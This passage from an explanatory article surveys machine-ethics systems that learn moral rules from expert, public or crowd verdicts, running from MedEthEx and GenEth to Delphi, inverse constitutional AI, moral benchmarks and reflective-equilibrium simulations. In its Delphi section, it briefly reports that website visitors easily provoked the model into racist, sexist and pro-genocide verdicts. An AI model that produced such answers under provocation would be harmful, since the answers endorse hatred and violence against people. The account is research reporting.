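A simpler learner would have given each duty a fixed weight and added up the weighted differences. Anderson and colleagues thought this too crude, and two of their own cases show why. Let *w* be the combined weight of avoiding harm and doing good, and *a* the weight of autonomy. The verdict to try again with the chemotherapy patient requires 2*w* > 2*a*, so *w* must be greater than *a*. The verdict to accept the religious patient's refusal requires 3*a* > 4*w*, so *w* must be less than three quarters of *a*. No positive weights satisfy both conditions. The experts let full autonomy override everything else, but it adds only one point to the autonomy score.

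### GenEth: finding out which features matter

MedEthEx's designers chose its duties in advance. GenEth, which Anderson and Anderson introduced in 2014, starts with no duties and acquires them in a dialogue with an ethicist. The ethicist describes a dilemma with two possible actions, then enters cases, naming the morally relevant features and the right action in each. The program infers a duty to maximise a feature that is present in the right action and a duty to minimise one that is present in the wrong action.

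Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, reason that an action cannot be right in one case and wrong in another if the two cases have the same features to the same degree. If two cases with identical descriptions get opposite verdicts and both verdicts are correct, the descriptions must have left something out. When the program detects such a contradiction, the ethicist either adds a feature or uses a finer scale for an existing one.

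GenEth would have detected such a contradiction in the care-home nurses' first verdicts on religious and non-religious refusals. An ethicist who trusted both verdicts could then have added the feature "refuses for religious reasons", and the program would have learned the nurses' prejudice as a duty. The ethicist could instead have corrected the verdict, since GenEth lets users edit and delete cases. The program can show that a feature may be missing, but a person has to decide whether the description or the verdict is wrong. Adding features freely also makes overfitting easier.

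Anderson and Anderson illustrate GenEth with a car that can take control from its driver. They use five features: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. In one of the six training cases, the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, and the car should not interfere. In another, the driver is about to hit a person and has not begun to brake, and the car should take over. The program learned a rule with five clauses that fits all six verdicts.

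The rule contradicts itself when one action is better at preventing a collision and the other is better at preventing harm to a person. Under one clause, an action is preferable if it does better on collisions, and under another, if it does better on harm to people, regardless of how it does on the other duty. Each action is therefore preferable to the other. None of the six training cases set these two duties against each other, so nothing in the data prevented this result. The Andersons say that the rule does not cover everything an assisted-driving system would have to do and that more cases would refine it. But more cases would fix this contradiction only if someone thought to include one where the two duties conflict.

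To test GenEth, the Andersons adapted Alan Turing's 1950 proposal for judging whether a machine is intelligent. In their "Ethical Turing Test", ethicists answer questions about dilemmas, and the program passes if enough of its answers match theirs. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions on four subjects: medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question.

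This result is weaker than it looks, because about 60% of the questions were cases on which the program had trained. Also, one of the five judges was the project's ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it in 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. The Andersons expected to improve the score by rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer. That would test the learned rule more directly, but the cases a robot meets at work will not be described as clearly.

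The ethicists disagreed most about refused treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx was built for, even though the Andersons had chosen medicine for its consensus. The Andersons reply that an autonomous machine is unlikely to handle refused treatment because the matter is so sensitive, and that the ethicists agreed more clearly on the other three subjects.

The Andersons also put a learned principle into a prototype based on Nao, a small humanoid robot. A supervisor enters when a patient should take a medicine, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, the greatest benefit of taking it, and the number of hours before the harm would occur or the benefit would be lost. The robot raises or lowers the duty scores as the hours pass, and uses the principle to choose its next action. A later set of duties was broader. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) lists keeping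 commitments, staying ready for use and preventing immobility among the principle's features.

### Breeding weights for moral reasons

MedEthEx and GenEth each refine a single rule, whereas *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) compares many candidate rules by how well they reproduce the same verdicts.

Their system represents a moral reason as a fact that counts for or against an action with a certain weight. Other facts can change that weight. An *amplifier* increases it, an *attenuator* reduces it and an *undercutter* cancels it. For each action, the system adds the weights of the reasons for it and subtracts the weights of the reasons against it. The action with the highest total is required, and if several tie, each is permissible.

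In the example that Alcaraz and colleagues use, your mother has given you a piece of cake and made you promise to eat it. Your hungry niece is sitting next to you, but she stole a toy from another child earlier in the day. You can either eat the cake or give it to her. The reasons have these weights:

- **For eating it:** your promise (2) and your own pleasure (2).
- **For giving it away:** your niece's hunger (3) and her pleasure (2).
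- **Against giving it away:** it would be unfair to reward the theft (3).

Eating the cake wins by 4 to 2. You then learn that your niece sincerely regrets the theft, which is an attenuator with a weight of 2. Your mother also releases you from your promise, which is an undercutter.

| What is known | Eat it | Give it away | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither new fact | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 2 − 3 = 2 | eat it |
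| Only the regret | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 | either |
| Only the release | 0 + 2 = 2 | 3 + 2 − 3 = 2 | either |
| Both | 0 + 2 = 2 | 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 | give it away |

Alcaraz and colleagues tried four formulas. The table uses the simplest, which subtracts an attenuator's weight from the reason's weight. In the other three, modifiers multiply or divide that weight. All four favour giving the cake away when both new facts hold.

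Modifiers can express what fixed weights could not about the patients in MedEthEx. A patient's full autonomy could act as an amplifier, making their refusal a much stronger reason to accept their decision.

Alcaraz and colleagues chose the weights in the cake example by hand. To learn weights from verdicts, they used a *genetic algorithm*, a search method modelled on natural selection:

1. Create ten candidates. Each is a list of weights between 0 and 5, with one weight for every reason and modifier. All the weights start at 2.5.
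2. Give each candidate a *fitness* score, which is the number of training cases in which its weights yield exactly the permissible actions recorded in the data.
3. Keep the fitter candidates.
4. Replace 40% of the population with offspring, each of which takes the first part of its list from one parent and the rest from the other.
5. Change one randomly chosen weight in each candidate to a random value.
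6. Repeat from step 2 for up to 100 generations, and return the fittest candidate.

The fitness score is a plain count of matches, like the one the care-home designers began with. It gives no credit for simplicity.

For the experiments, Alcaraz and colleagues generated random networks of reasons and modifiers, calculated the correct actions and then deleted the weights. These calculated actions served as the verdicts, in place of an ethicist's judgments. Each run had 200 training cases and 300 new test cases, and each case had five possible actions.

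| Condition | Accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|
| 50 reasons and modifiers | about 90% |
| 100 reasons and modifiers | above 80% |
| 50 reasons and modifiers, with a 40% chance of replacing each training verdict at random | 91% to 95%, depending on the formula |
| No learning, all weights equal | 62% to 73%, depending on the formula |

The last row shows how much the designers contribute by deciding which facts are reasons and which actions those facts favour. With that structure and no learning, the system was correct about two thirds of the time. Learning the weights added 22 to 28 percentage points to its accuracy on data generated by the same formula.

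The tolerance for wrong verdicts is impressive, but the errors were random. Random errors push the weights in no particular direction, so they can largely cancel out over many cases. A prejudice that all the judges share does not cancel out, because it pushes the weights the same way each time.

Alcaraz and colleagues always used 200 training cases, so the experiments do not show how few would be enough. They measured whether the verdicts were right but not whether separate runs arrived at the same weights, which there is little reason to expect. Halving every weight in the cake example leaves all four verdicts the same, so no number of verdicts could reveal the true weights. Even the formula is hard to identify from verdicts. When one of the more complicated formulas had generated the data, a learner that used the simple one still got 95% of new cases right. This hardly matters for a robot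 that only has to act, but it is a serious obstacle for someone who hopes to discover how much a promise really weighs against a child's hunger.

The comparison is also narrower than one between moral theories, because all ten candidates use the same reasons and differ only in how much weight they give them. Alcaraz and colleagues point out that the framework can express different theories. For example, an act utilitarian would count only the consequences of an action as reasons, while a follower of Ross would also count promises. One could therefore give each theory its own network of reasons, fit the weights of each and compare the results, though their experiments did not do this.

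The genetic algorithm can learn from contradictory verdicts, while GenEth uses inductive logic programming, which cannot do so until someone removes the contradictions. But the genetic algorithm produces a list of numbers, and GenEth produces a rule that an ethicist can read. GenEth's users can also trace each clause of the rule to the cases behind it, so a robot's designers can answer a complaint by pointing to a similar case on which ethicists agreed.

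### Moral judgement in the descriptions

In all of these systems, the learner receives cases already described in moral terms. With MedEthEx, a doctor decides whether the patient with the disfiguring growth is refusing surgery out of depression or has calmly accepted living with it, and enters a +1 or a +2. Two doctors who disagree about the patient's state of mind will enter different numbers and may get opposite advice from the same rule. Anderson and colleagues planned to guide users with a series of questions drawn up with ethicists' help. This would make the scoring more uniform, but the scores would still depend on the user's answers.

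Alcaraz and colleagues likewise take the network of reasons as given, suggest that professional ethicists could supply it, and describe their framework as not yet ready for real-world use. *ApplE* (2025), which presents a formal vocabulary for describing ethical decisions, notes that systems that mainly used learning algorithms resolved dilemmas only in narrow domains. It recommends combining learning with explicit knowledge and inference.

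The learners also treat the verdicts as correct. Anderson and colleagues took the MedEthEx rule as support for Ross's view that the duty to avoid harm is stricter than the duty to do good. But the verdicts came from experts in medical ethics, who may well have held that view already. The rule is useful as a precise statement of something implicit in their judgements, but it is not independent evidence that the judgements are right.

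### Should machines act only where ethicists agree?

The Andersons respond to doubts about the verdicts by using only verdicts on which ethicists agree. They apply the same restriction to machines' actions, recommending in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) that a human stay involved where there is no agreement on the ethics. An advisory program like MedEthEx can easily do this because it can leave a difficult decision to its user.

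Anderson and Anderson do not expect the restriction to rule out much. They argue that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat humans than on how humans should treat one another. This is plausible for a robot that reminds patients to take their medication. It has no career or family of its own to weigh against a patient's needs, so many of the conflicts that divide ethicists do not arise.

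The objection that the restriction leaves out the hard cases is most serious where no human can take over. Ben Byford, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, points out that in many areas humans cannot react quickly enough, and that passengers in a self-driving car are unlikely to stay alert.

It is also unclear how much agreement amounts to a consensus. In the test of GenEth, all five ethicists agreed with the program on 17 of the 28 questions. The Andersons counted a majority as a consensus, so the machine could act in all 28 cases. If they had required unanimity, it could have acted in only 17. In some of their later work, they look beyond ethicists to public opinion.

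The restriction also makes it harder to choose between rule systems. Verdicts that nearly everyone accepts can eliminate a theory that permits killing one person to save five, but they cannot distinguish between two systems that both fit them. Those systems will differ mainly in the disputed cases, which the Andersons exclude from the test set. A learned rule will still give an answer in many disputed cases, because it covers more situations than it was trained on. The machine therefore needs a separate way to recognise that a case is disputed.

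### Rule learning in 2025 and 2026

Much of the field has moved away from explicit rules. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) describes a trend towards reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Developers often let people train the machine or comment on its behaviour without asking whether those people's feedback is suitable. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the resulting moral behaviour does not carry over to new environments, and that the only justification the machine can give for a decision is that it maximised the reward.

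Meanwhile, researchers have continued to develop the logical approach. *Towards an ILP Application in Machine Ethics* (Lisi, 2020) applied inductive logic programming to codes of ethics for online customer service, using a kind of logic in which a general rule holds unless an exception applies. *Towards practical ethics for AI* (2026) proposes a framework for deriving practical ethical rules from experience and illustrates it with medical cases. *XAI-LAW* (2026) presents a logic-programming tool that models, explains and learns legal decisions.

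*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build up a system's moral reasons from corrections. GRACE is a set of controls placed around another AI system, such as a therapy chatbot. One module works out which types of action are morally permissible, the AI system chooses the most effective of these, and a guard blocks any that aren't permissible. A moral adviser, either one person or a committee, reviews what the system does. When it goes wrong, the adviser states what it should have done and for what reason. For example, if the chatbot carried on with a session after a patient mentioned self-harm, the adviser could reply that the mention was a reason to assess the risk.

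A correction of this kind contains more information than a verdict alone. MedEthEx had to infer from four patients which differences mattered, whereas GRACE receives the relevant reason with each correction and can therefore acquire reasons that its designers did not list. But GRACE also depends more on its adviser, whom Jahn and colleagues treat as the ultimate authority. An adviser who gives a bad reason for a good verdict will teach the system to act badly in other cases where that reason applies. Early implementations exist for reinforcement learning and for language models, but Jahn and colleagues argue for the design mainly through worked scenarios and leave its empirical evaluation to future work.

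In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) replaced the experts with a larger group of 101 participants, who judged 300 scenarios in which someone kills, deceives or breaks the law. Participants could blame the action, support it or remain neutral. Their system, COMETH, groups scenarios that drew similar patterns of judgement and uses a language model to help describe what they have in common. COMETH scored about 60% on alignment with the majority's judgements, roughly double the score of a language model asked directly.

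## What happens when the verdicts come from the public and the learner is a language model?

When ethicists disagree, the designers of a machine can ask the public instead. In *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (2020), Awad, the Andersons and a fourth researcher recommend that policymakers generally rely on experts and use citizens' preferences as a tiebreaker when the experts cannot agree. They give the example of a German commission that wrote guidelines for automated cars. A programmer cannot derive a rule from an explanation of those guidelines, according to which a car's software must neither save the driver unconditionally nor put the driver's well-being last.

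### Turning public votes into a policy

The proposed method has four steps:

1. Experts choose the features that may matter, such as the number of lives at stake or whether people are obeying the law.
2. Researchers combine these features into *vignettes*, short descriptions of dilemmas with two possible actions.
3. Members of the public choose an action in each vignette, and the program treats the majority's choice as the correct verdict.
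4. Inductive logic programming, the technique behind MedEthEx and GenEth, finds a rule that fits the verdicts. The machine follows the rule, and policymakers read a version of it in ordinary language.

Awad and colleagues tried this on 16 vignettes from the Moral Machine, a website about driverless cars. In each vignette, a car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The groups differ in size (one person or two), in sex, and in whether they are crossing legally. In half the vignettes, all the pedestrians are children. About 1,200 people gave some 15,500 answers, and in every vignette the majority spared whoever was crossing legally.

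A single condition on legality would therefore fit all 16 verdicts. The program instead learned a rule with two clauses, which also contain conditions on the numbers of women, men and children. It stops refining a clause once the clause excludes every rejected action, so its rule may not be the simplest one that fits.

To get a more readable policy, Awad and colleagues used a second search, which starts with the strictest possible rule and relaxes it until it covers every preferred action. An action scores +1 on legality for each law-abiding pedestrian it spares and −1 for each law-breaker it spares. The majority's choice always scores 3 points higher than the alternative. But their worked example uses verdicts from an invented policy rather than the public's. The resulting rule allows the preferred action to score 3 points lower on legality, and in the first vignette it ranks each action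 above the other. The same search on the public's verdicts gives a rule that requires the preferred action to score 3 points higher, which in these vignettes means sparing the people who are crossing legally.

The vignettes cannot show what the public wants when both groups are obeying the law, because the two groups differed in legality in every vignette. Awad and colleagues suggest that the policy might support saving a driver over pedestrians who are crossing illegally, but none of the 16 cases involved a driver. They also acknowledge that the experts' choice of features can be biased and strongly affect the result. The website's users were mostly young, male and college-educated, so the method would work better with a nationally representative sample.

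### Delphi: learning from 1.7 million judgements

Someone had to describe each vignette as a row of numbers before the program could use it. A language model, which learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text, can work from a description in ordinary words. In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI opened a website where anyone could type in a situation and get a moral verdict from a language model called Delphi. Delphi's verdict was "it's good" for helping a friend and "it's bad" for helping a friend spread fake news.

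In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. They compiled it from existing datasets, and about 1.5 million entries came from one of them, Social Chemistry. Most of the judges were educated, white Americans doing paid online tasks. People made fewer than 1.7 million separate judgements, because software produced some entries by altering others. For example, it turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into a statement that doing so is rude, which Delphi then had to learn to reject.

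Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi as a large-scale version of the procedure that Rawls proposed in 1951. They argued that learning from examples leaves less room for researchers' own values than writing rules does. Delphi resembles Rawls's procedure only partly, because it learned from whoever had done the online tasks rather than from judges chosen for their competence, and no one can read its 11 billion numerical parameters as principles.

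Delphi matched people's verdicts on 92.8% of the judgements held back from training. GPT-3, a leading general-purpose model of the period, matched 60.2%, or 82.8% when given some examples to imitate. Delphi reached 86.9% with a thousandth of its training data, so the other 99.9% added only about six percentage points.

Visitors to the website soon found verdicts that hardly anyone would accept. In an example from Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi classified spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children as reasonable, $15,000 or even $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors also found it easy to get racist, sexist and pro-genocide answers. Within days the website carried a disclaimer, and soon afterwards visitors had to tick three boxes before asking anything. *A word on machine ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) is a rebuttal of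 the project.

The test on held-back judgements had not revealed these failures because those judgements came from the same datasets as the training data. The datasets covered everyday life and contained few questions such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs. The public sent Delphi more than four million queries, and many visitors were trying to make it give bad answers.

Jiang and colleagues later tested Delphi for bias with about 8,000 statements that a particular group has a particular human right, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall, but with 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, it disagreed with only 0.2%. Delphi had apparently learned both that poor people are often denied rights and that most people think this is wrong.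 A collection of everyday judgements mixes information about how people are treated with views about how they should be treated, and a robot that acts on it needs only the views.

In the journal version, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, conclude that learning from examples should be combined with explicit principles. They cite Rawls's later view that ethical theory must work "from both ends". They tried two remedies. The first was to collect new judgements on queries that Delphi had got wrong and train it on those as well, which reduced its disagreement with the human rights statements from 1.3% to 0.7%. The second was a hybrid system that works as follows:

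1. It rephrases the situation and splits it into parts. "Mass genocide for greater good" contains "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good".
2. It gets a verdict on each part and each rephrasing from Delphi, and further verdicts from ten moral rules by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill".
3. It links verdicts that ought to agree. Two wordings of the same act, for instance, should get the same verdict.
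4. It searches for the most consistent combination of verdicts, discards those that do not belong to it, and takes its final judgement from the rest.

The hybrid did 3.7% better than Delphi on provocative queries from the public and 2.0% worse on the Norm Bank. The slightly worse fit with the Norm Bank may be acceptable, since a rule that corrects a common prejudice also lowers the fit with people who share it. But the hybrid goes only part of the way to reflective equilibrium, because it can use rules to overturn verdicts but cannot revise a rule in response to them.

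### Extracting written principles from people's choices

Companies that train chatbots also have large collections of human judgements without any stated principles. A person typically reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one, which records a choice but no reason. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, developed a method for finding written principles that would explain such choices. The name refers to *constitutional AI*, in which developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to give feedback during training. The inverse method starts with the feedback and looks for a constitution *c* that maximises

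agreement(pₒ, p_M(c)), where |c| ≤ n

Here pₒ is the set of recorded choices, p_M(c) is the set of choices a language model M makes when it follows the constitution, and n is the maximum number of principles. Agreement is the percentage of choices that match. This method counts matches as the care-home designers did, but adds a limit on the number of principles so that it can't write a separate one for every choice.

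The search has five steps:

1. Show a language model one pair of responses at a time, together with the person's choice, and ask for principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Group principles that have similar meanings.
3. Keep one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. Ask the model which response each principle favours in each pair, or whether the principle is irrelevant there, and compare the answers with the recorded choices.
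5. Discard principles that do not help or that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. Rank the rest by their number of correct answers minus their number of incorrect ones, and keep the top n.

The ranking favours principles that apply often. Suppose there are 100 pairs. A principle about politeness applies to 80 of them and is right about 50 and wrong about 30, so it scores 20. One about warning people of dangerous drug combinations applies to 12 and is right about all of them, so it scores 12. If it had applied to only nine pairs, the method would have discarded it, however serious the danger.

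Findeis and colleagues tested the method on three small sets of invented preferences and on human choices from AlpacaEval, a dataset for comparing chatbots. They reversed the human choices to see whether a constitution could make a model go against its own tendencies. The table gives the average agreement over six runs. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Preferences to explain | Full method | Without steps 4 and 5 |
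|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary tastes, such as cats over dogs | 87% | 52% |
| Truthful, helpful and polite answers | 92% | 69% |
| The opposite: false, useless and rude answers | 84% | 31% |
| Human choices, reversed | 66% | 41% |

Testing the principles against the recorded choices matters because plausible explanations picked without testing did no better than chance on arbitrary tastes, and worse than chance when the preferences went against the model's own.

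When Findeis and colleagues left the human choices unchanged, the constitution did not improve agreement, because the model already agreed with most people without it. This complicates comparisons between moral rule systems, since a high score may be evidence about the model rather than the rules. A language model is trained on a great deal of ordinary moral opinion, so it may match a panel's verdicts without applying the principles it was given.

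Some principles that fit the data are hard to defend. In tests on much larger collections, "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to 97% of the pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and matched people's choices in 57% of those. A principle that favours numbered lists matched their choices in 73% of the AlpacaEval pairs to which it applied. Findeis and colleagues warn that their method cannot show that people used any of these principles, and that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well. Most of the choices were also about which answer is better, and many had little to do with ethics.

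### Reasons, rare cases and conflicts between principles

Asking people for their reasons can help narrow down the explanations for their verdicts. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two possible responses both ask what this means, and the person judging them preferred the longer one. The judge wrote that the shorter one seemed dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase the request in English. Without that reason, one might infer that the judge preferred more detail.

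Bell and colleagues turn such written reasons into candidate principles, group and summarise them, and keep those that best predict people's choices. They also add general principles from a survey that asked people what rules AI should follow, selecting those most typical of the answers, whether or not they predict any choices. The survey is necessary because people comparing the responses of a well-behaved chatbot seldom see anything dangerous, so their choices contain little information about safety.

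In a survey, people preferred the resulting constitution to one produced by the inverse method, both for themselves and for general use, and found it more coherent and more morally grounded. Bell and colleagues also trained a model on each constitution. The model trained on theirs placed more emphasis on ethics and safety, but the two models' scores on standard benchmarks hardly differed, so those benchmarks barely measure the qualities that led people to prefer one constitution over the other.

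Even a good list of principles is incomplete as a rule system if it does not settle conflicts between them. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of applying the same list. In one, a language model reads all the principles and decides which of two responses is better. In the other, the model compares the responses on each principle separately, and the response that is better on more principles wins. The two procedures agreed on only 73% of pairs, averaged over three datasets and six models.

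The choice of model matters too. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed 73% of the time about which response it favoured, compared with 81% for a model checked against itself. In a constitution of this kind, the language model that applies the principles also settles conflicts between them, so replacing the model may change the machine's ethics even if the principles stay the same.

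Clifford and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding weak principles early and having a model rewrite borderline ones, using examples where each principle succeeded and where it failed.

| | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Matches with people's choices, model reads the whole list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Matches with people's choices, majority of principles | 60.7% | 64.6% |
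| Agreement between the two procedures | 73.4% | 78.4% |

Taking a simple majority of the refined principles predicts people's choices almost as well as relying on a model's discretion to apply them. This helps anyone who has to explain a decision, because they can list the principles on each side. But both procedures get about a third of the choices wrong.

### Reflective equilibrium with a machine taking part

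The inverse method adjusts principles to fit choices but does not change the choices. Findeis and colleagues suggest that people who discover a bad principle could delete it from the constitution or remove the choices that support it from the data. If someone notices the principle in favour of long-winded answers and decides that the choices behind it were mistakes, they are revising judgements in the light of a principle, as Goodman and Rawls described.

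Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023), in *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, propose that people and machines seek reflective equilibrium together. They build on a standard design for software that adapts itself, in which a program monitors its surroundings, analyses what it finds, plans a change and carries it out. The person and the machine share a store of the three elements of wide reflective equilibrium: moral principles, judgements about cases and background theories. Either can raise an objection, but the person makes the final decision.

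Jonker and colleagues give the example of a program that helps someone negotiate fairly. A fair outcome might reward each side in proportion to what it invested, give both sides the same, or favour the side in greater need. The program can score an offer on each measure and point out when a negotiator who claims to value equality keeps making unequal offers. The negotiator then has to change either the offers or the principle. Jonker and colleagues do not think wide reflective equilibrium supplies anything close to an algorithm for moral decisions, so they would probably not want to leave the revision to a formula like the one in Beisbart, Betz and Brun's model.

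*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the same philosophical method to the alignment of language models, the effort to make them act according to human values.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote principles for them rather than fitting principles to data. Its constitution, published in January 2026, mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but sets firm rules for a few high-stakes matters. Anthropic hopes that Claude will reach a kind of reflective equilibrium in which, after careful thought, it endorses the document's core values. This differs from Rawls's account in that the company writes the principles and the machine would come to agree with them. Training a model on a document makes it more likely to endorse that document, so Claude's agreement would be weak evidence that the values are right.

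Principles that people argue for and principles fitted to data have different weaknesses. An author who thinks chatbots should be concise can propose that principle and give reasons for it, even if most people pick the longer answer. The inverse method would reject the principle because it predicts people's choices badly. But anyone can check how well a fitted principle matches the data, while there is no comparable measure of how good an author's reasons are. Bell and colleagues' survey tried to find out whether people accept a set of principles, though people can also agree on bad ones.

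A model that takes part in reflection also needs principles and verdicts that are stable enough to compare. *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, a 2026 survey by Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan, describes two relevant studies. In one, models picked the moral of a fable and then sometimes rejected their own answer when the researchers framed the choice differently. In the other, Chiu and Choi compared models' choices in everyday dilemmas with principles published by OpenAI and Anthropic. They found that written instructions had only a limited effect on which values a model put first.

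### What moral benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a shared set of test cases for comparing systems. Dennis and colleagues review seven recent benchmarks for language models.

| Benchmark | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Ethics Benchmark | Match with people's answers to moral questionnaires and dilemmas, and consistency across scenarios | Ambiguous and changing real situations |
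| MoralBench | Match with people's answers to questions about several basic moral concerns, such as liberty | The quality of the reasons given |
| Greatest Good Benchmark | Attitudes to helping everyone equally and to harming some people for the benefit of others | Moral questions outside utilitarianism |
| Moral Compass | Ethical scores for single actions in real-world cases | A human check of every case |
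| UniMoral | Choices, principles, relevant factors and consequences, in six languages | Other languages and tasks |
| Morables | Ability to identify the morals of 709 fables and stories | Whether the model had memorised the answers |
| DailyDilemmas | Which values a model favours in 1,360 everyday dilemmas | Whether its choices are right |

Most of these benchmarks test what a model says about a case, which may differ from what it does. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that classifies revenge pornography as wrong but makes a moral decision only when a user asks for some and it refuses. The right action for a person is also not always the right one for a machine. Even if a robot gives good advice about when a nurse should override a patient's refusal, it may be wrong for the robot to override one itself.

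The survey calls for systems that give reasons as well as verdicts. Someone who disagrees with a machine's decision may still accept that the machine made it competently if they can see which considerations it weighed and how. Research on rule-based systems has paid more attention to such considerations than research on language models has, but it has few shared tests. Dennis and colleagues know of no machine ethics benchmark used outside the team that developed it. Results for language models also go out of date quickly, because a company can change a model without changing its name. Dennis and colleagues therefore recommend recording the date, the version and all the settings of each test.

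Some critics argue that no moral benchmark can exist. Dennis and colleagues think researchers should build one together, but that it should allow a range of acceptable answers where communities reasonably differ. Allowing this range would make the benchmark fairer to people with minority views, but less useful for choosing between rule systems. For example, if both "accept" and "call" had counted as correct for the religious refusal in the care home, that case could not have distinguished "Always accept" from "Prevent harm".

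## Do competing systems end up agreeing?

Two care homes could each run a contest between rule systems and end up with robots that treat the same refusal differently. Some people expect these differences to disappear as designers keep correcting their rules. David Cooper, who has proposed a system of "computational morality" for artificial general intelligence, makes this claim about moral theories in general.

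According to Cooper, a moral theory typically starts from an inadequate idea. Critics point to cases where it gives a bad verdict, and its supporters repair it, often by borrowing a feature from a rival. People recognise the bad verdicts because they intuitively understand, at least in part, a higher-level morality that they cannot define. Each repair therefore brings the theory closer to that morality, and rival theories closer to one another. Cooper thinks the same applies to politics, where someone could start from communism, socialism, liberalism or capitalism and adjust each until all four produced the same policies. Cooper proposes that the underlying rule is to imagine being everyone affected by a decision and to minimise the harm to oneself on that basis.

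The care-home contest went partly as Cooper would expect. When the designers added a clause about danger to others to "Check for confusion", they gave it a feature of "Prevent harm". But "Prevent harm" could also have reached a perfect fit, and the two robots would still disagree about a clear-headed resident who refuses an important medicine. Cooper also concedes that as theories improve, their remaining faults become harder to identify and the direction of further progress becomes less clear. The repairs could therefore stop before the theories agree.

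### Convergence within one person and between people

Convergence *within one person* means that the same starting judgements always lead to the same end state. Convergence *between people* means that different starting judgements lead to the same end state, or at least to more similar end states. In 2010 the philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued that convergence within each person is necessary but not sufficient for people to count on reaching a single shared end state.

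Suppose a nurse called Ana could end up with either "Check for confusion" or "Prevent harm", depending on which conflict she happened to resolve first. She might then disagree with a colleague, or even with herself if she started again. Now suppose Ana always ends up with "Check for confusion" and her colleague Ben always ends up with "Prevent harm", because they began with different judgements about clear-headed residents. Each of them converges on a single rule, but they still disagree. Kelly and McGrath granted convergence within one person for the sake of argument, but denied that convergence between people would follow.

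Their argument is about a single shared end state. People can move closer together even if none of them has a unique end state, so this weaker kind of convergence needs separate evidence.

### Simulating 26,000 starting points

Freivogel looked for both kinds of convergence with Beisbart, Betz and Brun's model, in which a person alternately revises a theory and a set of commitments to raise a score. A program generated 13,000 small topics, each with seven sentences and five to eight arguments connecting them. The sentences had logical relations to one another but no content. For each topic, the program drew two random sets of starting commitments, representing two people starting to think about the same question. Freivogel counted only full equilibria, the best end states the model allows.

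| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 26,000 | |
| Starting points that led to at least one full equilibrium | 13,621 | 52% of starting points |
| Starting points that led to exactly one | 10,440 | 77% of those 13,621 |
| Pairs in which both people had exactly one | 2,444 | |
| Pairs in which both people reached the same one | 648 | 27% of those 2,444 |

Convergence within one person is common in the model but not guaranteed. It fails only when options tie for the highest score and the model chooses among them at random. Freivogel followed every branch that could result. Seven sentences leave limited room for ties, but Freivogel expects many more ties on realistic topics.

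The percentages also come from a selection that favours the method, because they exclude the nearly half of starting points that never led to a full equilibrium. Freivogel set these aside because critics cannot fairly blame the method for end states that fall short of its own standard. This makes sense in a debate about justification, but a robot has to act on whatever rules its designers have when they stop, even if those rules fall short of that standard.

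People can also come to disagree less without agreeing completely. Freivogel calls two sets of commitments *compatible* if someone could accept everything in both without contradiction. Where both people reached a full equilibrium, the share of compatible pairs rose from 7% to 31%. Most pairs that started compatible stayed compatible (83%), and 27% of the pairs that started incompatible became compatible.

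Part of this rise comes from people removing their own contradictions rather than moving towards each other. The random starting commitments were often inconsistent, and someone with inconsistent commitments is automatically incompatible with everyone else. Comparing two people's views sentence by sentence avoids this problem. Measured this way, average similarity rose more modestly, from 0.46 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1.

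Reflection occasionally moved two people's views further apart. On some topics, only a very unsystematic theory could account for both people's commitments. Each person instead chose a more systematic theory and adjusted their commitments to match, but the two theories contradicted each other.

### Fewer positions, but every answer survives

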